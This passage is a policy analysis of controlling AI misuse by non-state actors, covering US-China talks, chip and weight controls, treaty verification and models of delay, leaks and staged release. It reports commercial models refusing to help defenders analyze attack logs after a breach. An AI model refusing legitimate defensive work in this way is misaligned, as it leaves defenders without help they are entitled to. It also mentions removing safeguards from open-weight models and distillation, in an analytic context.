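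### What rival states have in common

The United States and China compete over AI, but neither gains if a terrorist uses a model to start a pandemic. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes that the two governments agree on basic safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up an emergency channel.

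Common safeguards would prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker whose request is refused by one country's models turns to the other country's models. Attackers can already do this with GLM-5.2, which refuses very little. The emergency channel would help if a group made an attack on one country look as though it came from the other.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese experts who responded to Chan, thinks this kind of cooperation is easier than most because the two countries only have to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, not limit their own AI development. Zheng also says they cannot do it alone, since an attacker can move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

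Another of the Chinese experts, Qi Haotian, supports cooperation in small steps but warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, which could leave poorer countries behind. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards. That approach works for closed models, but people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are published. For those models, the two governments would eventually have to choose between limiting the spread and accepting the risk.

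Rival powers have acted on a shared interest of this kind before. In 2004 the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia all have vetoes, unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing, and the requirement binds even countries that never joined the relevant treaties.

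Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that the resolution also requires them to reduce the risk of AI helping such groups. The resolution requires controls on "related materials", which include technology on a country's own export control list that could be used to design or make these weapons. So a government that put certain model weights on its list could argue that they fall under the resolution.

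But Resolution 1540 does not cover hacking, where models already help unskilled attackers the most. It also lets each government decide which laws are "appropriate", so a country that publishes its strongest models could claim to be complying. No inspectorate checks compliance. Pan and Cheng point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no mandate to monitor AI models, even those that could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

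### The 2026 talks

The Trump administration originally gave non-state groups as its reason for talking to China about AI. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue between the governments (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

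The American proposals became more specific in September. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover "both open and closed weight models". The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* adds that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information.

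The leaders agreed on less at their Washington summit that month. Afterward, the two governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical and mention neither non-state groups nor published weights. Reporting incidents can limit the damage from an attack but does not prevent attackers from obtaining a model.

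In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could lead to control, since a government has to know what a model can do before it can decide whether to allow its release. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent afterward described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers the two militaries' own use of AI and does not affect who else gets it.

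Britain, which will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, hopes to bring in more countries and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. The first three concern human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, and the fourth includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The announcement does not explain how the compact would treat open-weight models, although keeping AI from bad actors largely depends on this.

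### Shelter, proxies and open weights

Governments that share an interest in stopping terrorists can still disagree about who the terrorists are. Some states shelter groups that attack their rivals, or hire private hackers so that they can deny involvement. In March 2025, for example, the US Justice Department charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with hacking on behalf of China's security agencies. Employees of such a company can receive whatever the state gives it, and they may also work for themselves. Pakistan pardoned Abdul Qadeer Khan in 2004 and never let foreign investigators question him about his nuclear smuggling network.

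A government is still unlikely to give a proxy something that could kill the government's own people. States that shelter groups or use proxies are therefore a bigger obstacle to controlling hacking than to controlling pandemic weapons, because a sponsor of hacking can hope the damage stays abroad. An agreement limited to biology would cover less, but governments would have to give up much less to join it.

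Commercial competition is harder to overcome, because a company that publishes its weights gains customers while the whole world shares the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander say that nearly all Chinese models are open and that China uses them to embed its technology at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold China back, and they want the talks to avoid the subject. They also point out that the Trump administration promotes American open-weight models for their "geostrategic value". Both governments therefore encourage the release of open weights, which does more than any other practice to equip small groups.

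McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in preventing the release of some models, but thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. At official talks in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire favors closing the loopholes in those controls. He estimates that this could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, and thinks China would then have a reason to negotiate.

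This strategy could affect small groups in two opposite ways. A wider lead would delay the strongest Chinese open-weight models, and so delay the groups that wait for them. But Chinese companies publish their models partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves, so a worse shortage would give them more reason to publish the models they build. Nobody has estimated which effect is larger.

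McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement limiting China's AI capabilities. Verification is a serious problem for a promise not to train a model, since training takes place inside a guarded building, but it is much less of a problem for a promise not to publish one. Anyone can see within hours that a company has put a model's weights online, and testers can measure within days what the model can do. A government could still arrange a "leak" and deny responsibility, but if it did so often, the other side would conclude that the leaks were deliberate.

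## Technical, political and self-inflicted limits on control

Control fell short to some degree in all eight cases (six from AI, plus encryption and nuclear weapons). The reasons differ, and they affect whether control could work better next time. A government can hire more inspectors or stop approving sales, but it cannot stop people from copying a file that is already public.

### Telling the three kinds apart

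A limit on control is technical if it would remain even if every government and company wanted control to work. For example, nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A limit is political if universal agreement would remove it, but the supporters of control could not have removed it by themselves because others had conflicting interests or legal rights. It is self-inflicted if the supporters could have removed it by themselves, but instead granted exemptions, approved sales, neglected enforcement or released the capability.

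The targets of a control will always want to get around it, but that alone does not make a limit on control political. China wants American chips, yet the US government does not need China's agreement to decide whether to allow their sale.

| Case | Main limit | Main reason | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Political | Chinese developers gain customers by publishing, and Beijing allows it | Technical after release; self-inflicted in the US exemption |
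| Falling cost of a fixed capability | Technical | Better chips and algorithms make training cheaper | Political, since companies want the research to continue |
| US chip export controls on China | Self-inflicted | Washington approved sales, allowed rental and underfunded enforcement | Political, since industry and allies opposed stricter rules |
| Distillation and theft | Political | Rivals want the abilities, and US companies want to keep selling access | Technical, since useful answers are also training material |
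| Claude Mythos Preview | Political | Anthropic could not bind its competitors | Self-inflicted, through a contractor's weak security |
| June 2026 export license | Self-inflicted | Commerce restricted one company's models and left similar ones alone | Political, since the legal basis was doubtful |
| Encryption export controls | Political | Foreign suppliers, American industry and free-speech lawsuits | Technical, since programmers could write and copy the software |
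| Nuclear nonproliferation | Political | Some governments wanted the bomb, and others would not risk war to stop them | Self-inflicted, as when the US resumed aid to Pakistan |

Several of these entries are debatable. The chip entry depends on how much computing power reached Chinese companies through routes the US government had left open. Legal rentals and approved sales together supplied about twice as much as smuggling, and better-funded enforcement could have stopped some of the smuggling. Nvidia's interest in selling chips and the government's interest in the tariff are ordinary politics, but the administration could have refused the sales, and it needed only a new rule when it finally decided to restrict rentals.

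Falling costs are the only main limit on control classed as technical, and even that classification is open to dispute. If every government and company wanted control, they could agree to stop looking for better algorithms. But they could not unlearn the existing ones, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Distillation limits control for both technical and political reasons. A company cannot sell useful answers without also giving away training material. With universal agreement, Alibaba and Moonshot would have no reason to run large distillation campaigns against Claude, but a small group could still fine-tune an open-weight model on copied answers. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training.

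The June license could count as a success because the government may have gotten better safeguards in return for lifting the controls. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after difficult negotiations, in which Anthropic had to explain its classifiers and their limits. But if Anthropic's tests are right, other models already gave the same help, so the license did not keep the capability from anyone.

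Most of the main limits are political, but the cases are not equally important. Falling costs account for only one case in eight but matter more than that share suggests, because they limit how long any control over a fixed capability can last.

### When pessimism causes the failure

Control can also fail because officials think it is hopeless. They then have little reason to pay for inspectors or raise the subject with Beijing, and the resulting failure seems to prove them right. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep open weights out of the talks with China could have this effect, since governments can't agree to a limit that nobody proposes.

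Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a similar attitude among people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. Many were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it meant coordinating many people. Grace calls this a "can't do attitude", a habit of looking for reasons why something cannot happen. Grace also suspects that they treat small forces as either zero or infinite, for example by counting a temporary delay as no delay and a regulation that misses some dangerous projects as worthless. Grace admits that this diagnosis may be unfair.

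The same double standard can distort comparisons between control and hardening. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, but few people concluded that patching was infeasible.

Grace uses a simple game to show how much each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Building reduces a player's payoff by 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units instead. The table shows one player's expected payoff.

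| | Other player builds | Other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by doing whatever the other does. If q is the probability that the other player builds, building is worth −6q − (1 − q), or −1 − 5q, while refraining is worth −10q, so building is better whenever q is above 20 percent. A modest suspicion that the other player will build is therefore enough to start a race that leaves both worse off, and a credible promise not to build could prevent it.

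The payoffs are invented, and the result depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance is below 45 percent, building is the better choice even when the other player refrains, so expectations about the other player no longer matter. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights is probably in this position. It gains customers, and it may expect only a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. More optimism about control would not change its decision, although a penalty might. Pessimism therefore explains open releases at most partially. There is also little sign that it drove the approval of chip sales, which had obvious commercial motives.

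### Technologies that people held back

Grace also argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm that would mainly affect others.

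Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them:

- **Geoengineering.** Deliberately cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research it would need.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
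- **Vaccine trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost at 100,000 to 1 million lives.

Korzekwa attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and would lose its standing in medicine. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Companies built fewer nuclear plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed expensive.

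These cases show that a technology can be very valuable and still not spread, but they are weaker evidence that people could hold back dangerous AI. Korzekwa's main doubt is that much of the value would have gone to the public, so any one company may have had far less to gain than the totals suggest. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they build. Italy can also ban reactors on its own territory whatever France does, whereas a model published by one company reaches every country.

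Geoengineering is a closer comparison, because a country could act alone and affect everyone. But the norm against researching it was fragile. After a prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years. The cases also don't show that restraint is wise. Korzekwa considers public support for today's nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken.

### What a determined coalition would need

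If governments did want to control AI, they could start with tools they already have. Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of 35 measures in 2025. Fifteen faced no technological hurdle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and limiting the release of open models. Twelve needed significant work. The remaining eight, including chips that report their own location and monitoring of consumer hardware, lacked even a working prototype. The ratings do not account for whether people would accept a measure, and the fifteen also include espionage and tracking individual researchers.

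*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these measures in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly want to prevent human extinction, so they aim to halt progress toward superintelligence as well as misuse. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

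At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete a training run large enough to violate the treaty. Running a finished model is much easier. The 16 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a small group could still run a model published before the treaty. Barnett wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, because containing one afterward would mean monitoring even small clusters.

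The four years would shrink if algorithms kept improving, so the treaty would also ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support or check such a ban. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum. They could place auditors inside AI companies, as the US government has placed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets.

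The main weakness is that some research needs very little equipment. About half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, a scale Scher considers effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would need a large cluster to test them. Inspectors could check whether training there used unfamiliar methods.

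Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a fixed capability by at most 10 percent a year, compared with almost two-thirds at the historical rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Assuming a proportional slowdown is optimistic, because the remaining researchers would presumably pursue the most promising ideas. Secret data centers are the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research and a hidden project no longer has to recruit scientists.

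Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But existing institutions lack the necessary powers. For example, Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the international body that polices the chemical weapons ban cannot make an AI company submit its evaluations for outside review. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation, but it is voluntary.

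### The case for taking politics as given

A critic can accept all these distinctions and still reject control, because anyone choosing a policy now has to work with existing governments. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty is missing, and a treaty that nobody signs protects people no better than one that is technically impossible. A similar objection applies to self-inflicted limits. Governments approve sales and grant exemptions because companies, voters and officials want them to, and they will probably do it again. Realistic forecasts of control have to include such failures, just as forecasts of hardening have to include hospitals that never install their patches.

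Historical evidence supports the critic on the most ambitious regimes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. None of Korzekwa's three cases is a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that some verification problems may have no technical solution. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

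Their finding is a serious objection to a treaty that would stop the United States and China from building better AI for themselves, but a weaker one to an agreement not to publish dangerous weights, because both countries could keep using the models.

Political limits can also disappear. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates four as reversible, including company influence, weak enforcement and states' refusal to accept inspections. The five rated almost impossible to reverse all involve better methods or dangerous models that already exist. A government that waits for the politics to improve may therefore face a technical limit instead. Public opinion in the United States already favors caution. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

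A political limit therefore constrains some decision-makers more than others. An electric utility should plan as if no treaty will come, because it cannot bring one about. Congress sets the enforcement budget for chip controls, so it should not treat weak enforcement as fixed.

The critic also makes Toner's argument that control has to become more intrusive as costs fall. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. To keep covering the same capability, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years at the lower rate and within one year at the higher rate. Inspectors who began with small data centers would end up checking individual workstations. Barnett accepts that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

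A research ban is supposed to prevent this, but it would intrude in other ways. Scher lists measures such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and polygraphs, and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression.

Governments could avoid both forms of intrusion by leaving the limit at 16 chips and accepting that it will protect less over time. After two years of 3-fold annual progress, those chips could match the four-year training run in about five months. The limit would give defenders a few years to prepare, without requiring anyone to inspect home computers.

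## Expected harm when control leaks

A control that lets some attackers through may still prevent a lot of harm, or it may do more harm than good. A simple model shows what this depends on. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

### Delay and hardening together

Suppose a company builds a model with a dangerous hacking ability, and defenders start fixing flaws the same day. Attackers who had the model that day would do one unit of harm a year. As defenders fix more flaws, fewer attacks succeed, and after t years the harm has shrunk to e^(−ht) units a year, where h is the rate of hardening. This harm rate falls by 39 percent each year at h = 0.5 and by 86 percent at h = 2.

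If attackers have the model from the start, the harm adds up to 1/h units over all future years. If a control keeps it from all of them for D years, they miss the period when defenses are weakest, and the total is e^(−hD)/h. The control therefore cuts total harm by this share:

1 − e^(−hD)

A delay of half a year prevents 22 percent of the harm at h = 0.5 and 63 percent at h = 2. If nobody hardens anything, attackers do one unit of harm every year, and the same delay prevents 5 percent of the harm over ten years. A control that delays only some attackers prevents proportionally less harm. The table gives total harm in units.

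| Rate of hardening | No control | Control delays half the attackers | Control delays all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first ten years only) | 10.00 | 9.75 | 9.50 |
| h = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| h = 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With these numbers, hardening reduces harm more than control does. Raising h from 0.5 to 2 without any delay cuts harm by 75 percent, while a half-year delay without faster hardening cuts it by 22 percent. But adding the delay to faster hardening removes almost two-thirds of the remaining harm, bringing the total reduction to 91 percent.

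Delay prevents more harm in absolute terms when defenders work slowly, although the percentage reduction is larger when they work fast. A half-year delay prevents 0.50 units of harm with no hardening, 0.44 at h = 0.5 and 0.32 at h = 2. If criminals attack hospitals year-round, patients benefit from six months without attacks even if nobody uses the time to harden defenses. A delay without hardening is worthless only when attackers plan a single attack and will carry it out as soon as they can.

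All this assumes that defenders start before attackers do. If utilities fix their systems only once attacks begin, delaying the attacks also delays the fixes, and total harm stays the same.

### Controls that slow defenders

A control can also keep a model from people who would use it for defense. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face responded after OpenAI models broke into it in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Those models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

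Suppose a control delays no attacker but slows hardening from h = 2 to h = 1 for half a year. At the end of that period, attackers can still do 61 percent of the original yearly harm instead of 37 percent. Total harm rises 39 percent, from 0.50 to 0.70 units. If the same control also delays every attacker by half a year, total harm falls to 0.30 units, 39 percent less than with no control. The control breaks even when the attackers it delays account for exactly half the harm. Supporters of a control therefore have to show whom it delays, as well as for how long.

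Defenders may also slow down because a long delay makes the work seem less urgent. Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades, since a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and publishes it after a deadline, commonly 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how this protected period affects the speed and quality of the company's patch. According to the summary of that result in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best deadline is long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

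The same tradeoff appears in the simple model. A half-year delay with h = 2 leaves 0.18 units of harm. If a full year's delay lets defenders relax to h = 1, it leaves 0.37 units, twice as much. A restriction with an announced end date may therefore protect people better than a longer one without one.

Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds users, who decide whether an update is worth installing. It concludes that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. Hackers would then find many flaws anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep users from protecting themselves. AI models bring the world closer to that condition because they can search software for flaws at a cost of a few dollars.

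### Excluding most attackers

The main question for the largest harms is whether they happen at all. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A control that stops 90 of the groups lowers that chance to about 10 percent.

With 1,000 groups, a catastrophe is almost certain without the control, and the same control only lowers the chance to 63 percent. Cheaper models can therefore cancel out the benefit of a control by bringing in more groups, even if the control works as well as before. The control still reduces the expected number of catastrophes from ten to one, which is a large gain if a country can recover from each one, as it could from a long blackout. If the first catastrophe would end civilization, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one,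 which is still 63 percent.

Groups also differ in skill. Suppose ten skilled groups each have a 5.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and 90 unskilled groups each have a 0.5 percent chance, so that the average is still 1 percent. A control that stops only the unskilled groups stops 90 percent of all groups, but it reduces the chance of a catastrophe only from 64 to 43 percent.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to engineered plagues. If E people or organizations each have a probability P of ending civilization in any given year, civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). It has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years.

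To estimate E, Sotos searched a medical database and found about 180,000 authors with at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, there is an even chance that civilization ends within 3.8 years. If making a plague also required a lot of money, so that only 2,755 entities could do it, the figure would be 251 years.

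The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and so is the idea that any such author could make a plague. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and failed. E includes only those who could succeed against existing defenses, so better defenses reduce it just as control does. If control stops nine groups in ten and better defenses stop nine in ten of the rest, together they cut 1,000 groups to ten and the risk from near-certainty to 10 percent, which neither could do alone.

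### Leaks that serve one buyer and leaks that serve everyone

A smuggled chip serves one buyer, but published weights serve everyone, so control over a model fails completely at the first public leak.

Suppose five organizations hold copies of a dangerous model, and each leaks it at a rate of 0.2 a year. A single holder would keep the model private for five years on average. With five holders, the rates add up to 1 a year, so the expected time to the first leak is one year, and the chance of a leak within six months is 39 percent.

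The least careful holder has the most effect on how soon a leak happens. Suppose one organization has a leak rate of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, which again adds up to 1. Making the four careful organizations perfectly secure would lengthen the expected wait for a leak from 12 months to 15, while bringing the careless one down to 0.05 would lengthen it to four years.

Uncertainty about the leak date also makes delay less effective. If the weights leak after exactly one year, the delay prevents 86 percent of the harm at h = 2. If the wait is random but averages one year, it prevents 67 percent, because an early leak exposes people when their defenses are weakest and a late leak doesn't make up for it. For a random wait with leak rate L, the share prevented is h/(h + L).

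A competitor that publishes an equally capable model has the same effect as a leak. If an open-weight equivalent arrives after six months on average, that adds a rate of 2 per year to the holders' combined leak rate of 1 per year, and the expected wait until the first leak or release is four months. Perfect security at all five organizations would lengthen that wait only to six months. Weight security therefore helps much more when nobody else is close to publishing a similar model.

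### Whom withholding delays

Commey built a fuller model of who gets delayed when a company withholds an AI system. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute, for example by stealing weights, distilling a model, buying access from resellers or waiting for a foreign release. Defenders whom the company has not given access also look for a substitute, but often have fewer ways to get one. Each group finds a substitute after a random wait, at a yearly rate of λ_S for the attackers and λ_D for the defenders. Commey assumed, rather than measured, baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

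The discount rate ρ, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year, makes later years count for less. A group's expected time with the capability is then

λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

At the baseline, this gives attackers 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Withholding the model gives attackers the advantage whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, a result Commey calls access inversion.

Commey warns that this does not by itself justify publishing the weights. A third group, the opportunistic attackers, has almost no way to get a substitute. After a year of restriction at the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers have a 39 percent chance of still lacking one and defenders have a 50 percent chance, while nearly all opportunists still lack one. Publication gives the model to everyone who lacks it, so it increases opportunists' access the most. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm they would do and how much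 the defenders would prevent.

Commey also derives a threshold for release. Take everything publication would change except the harm done by sophisticated attackers: the benefits to users and defenders, minus the opportunists' misuse and the cost of being unable to withdraw the weights. Let g be this net benefit as a share of the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. In the simplest version of the model, publishing is better when

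λ_S > ρ(1 − g)/g

If g is one half, the threshold is 0.35, so publishing is better if sophisticated attackers would otherwise find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. If g is one quarter, they would have to find one within about 11 months. If misuse by opportunists outweighs all the benefits, g is negative, no threshold exists, and control is better however fast the sophisticated attackers are.

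In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one doesn't reduce what that state can do and may deprive defenders of a tool, so this can be justified only by preventing misuse by others. "China has it anyway" is therefore a good argument against restricting a model because of China, but a poor one when the concern is criminals.

### A head start for defenders

A company can give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later, or wait for somebody else to publish an equivalent. The head start works only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of this as

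μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. With μ = 2, λ = 0.95 and a six-month window, defenders succeed 52 percent of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance that defenders deploy first |
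|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 13 months | 12 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 13 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 24 months | 13 months | 6 months | 18% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window. In the last row, which is Commey's own example, even an unlimited window would raise the chance only from 11.0 to 11.1 percent. So if a company announces a year of exclusive access for defenders, we can infer little from the length alone about how much protection it provides.

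Landolt and colleagues model the race over each software flaw in more detail. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each side makes one attempt per week, with a chance of success that depends on the AI model it uses.

Their estimates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks to build an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. Users take up to 9 more weeks to install it. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the patch comes out first. Giving both sides the better model makes attacks more frequent and leaves defenders hardly better off, so defenders need a better model than the attackers have.

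For Mythos Preview, the best window in their model is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be under immediate release. In practice, defenders may have had slightly less time, four to five months, before GLM-5.3.

The match means little, because the window is only 12 weeks if the two sides fight over one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues also picked a cost of delay from the range in which a limited window comes out best. They took the chances of success from five versions of GPT-5.1 playing different security experts. Unlike Commey, they assume that attackers cannot get an equivalent model during the window. They present the result as support for releasing in stages, not as a recommended number of days.

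### Four release policies compared

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of each side, the amount of misuse and the benefits of access. Each policy is the best choice for at least one combination.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Where it tends to be best |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse |
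| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% | Higher misuse |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | Severe misuse and slow attackers |
| Publish weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

Safeguards can be worth adding to published weights even though skilled users can remove them, because they deter some opportunists. In Commey's baseline case, the best policy is to give defenders the model before publishing it, which does slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. The ideal head start is 1.72 years, but Commey allowed at most two years and cautions against treating the result as advice.

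The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, where safeguarded publication is best in 33.4 percent. A supporter of either policy could get a favorable share by adjusting the ranges.

Whether controlled access is best depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. For attackers' speed, the share falls from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. These results suggest that debates over open weights, which often focus on whether determined states will get a capability anyway, should give more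 attention to how many unskilled people would misuse a published model.

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which describes open-weight releases poorly. When Moonshot publishes a model, both sides can download it on the same day. If that were the only route to a substitute, λ_S and λ_D would be equal and access inversion would disappear. Access inversion can persist if attackers have extra routes, such as theft, or if defenders cannot run what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which rules out most small hospitals.

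Commey also assumes constant rates, so attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. But a competitor needs months to train an equivalent model. Suppose defenders take six months on average. Defenders finish first 63 percent of the time if the substitute always arrives after exactly six months, but only 50 percent of the time if it arrives at a constant rate with the same average wait. Constant rates therefore tend to understate the value of a short head start.

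### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear material, which they cannot guard perfectly everywhere. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) breaks the danger into steps. In its worked example, two groups are capable of trying to get a bomb or the material for one. Each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, and they choose among four ways to do it.

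| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Altogether, a group obtains something usable in 20 percent of attempts. The group then has a 40 percent chance of making it work and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6 percent of attempts end in a nuclear explosion. The resulting risk of an explosion is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

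Bunn offers these numbers as one plausible set, when other estimates of the risk over a decade ranged from 1 to 50 percent. Two decades without an attack are weak evidence against them, because that outcome had an even chance under the model.

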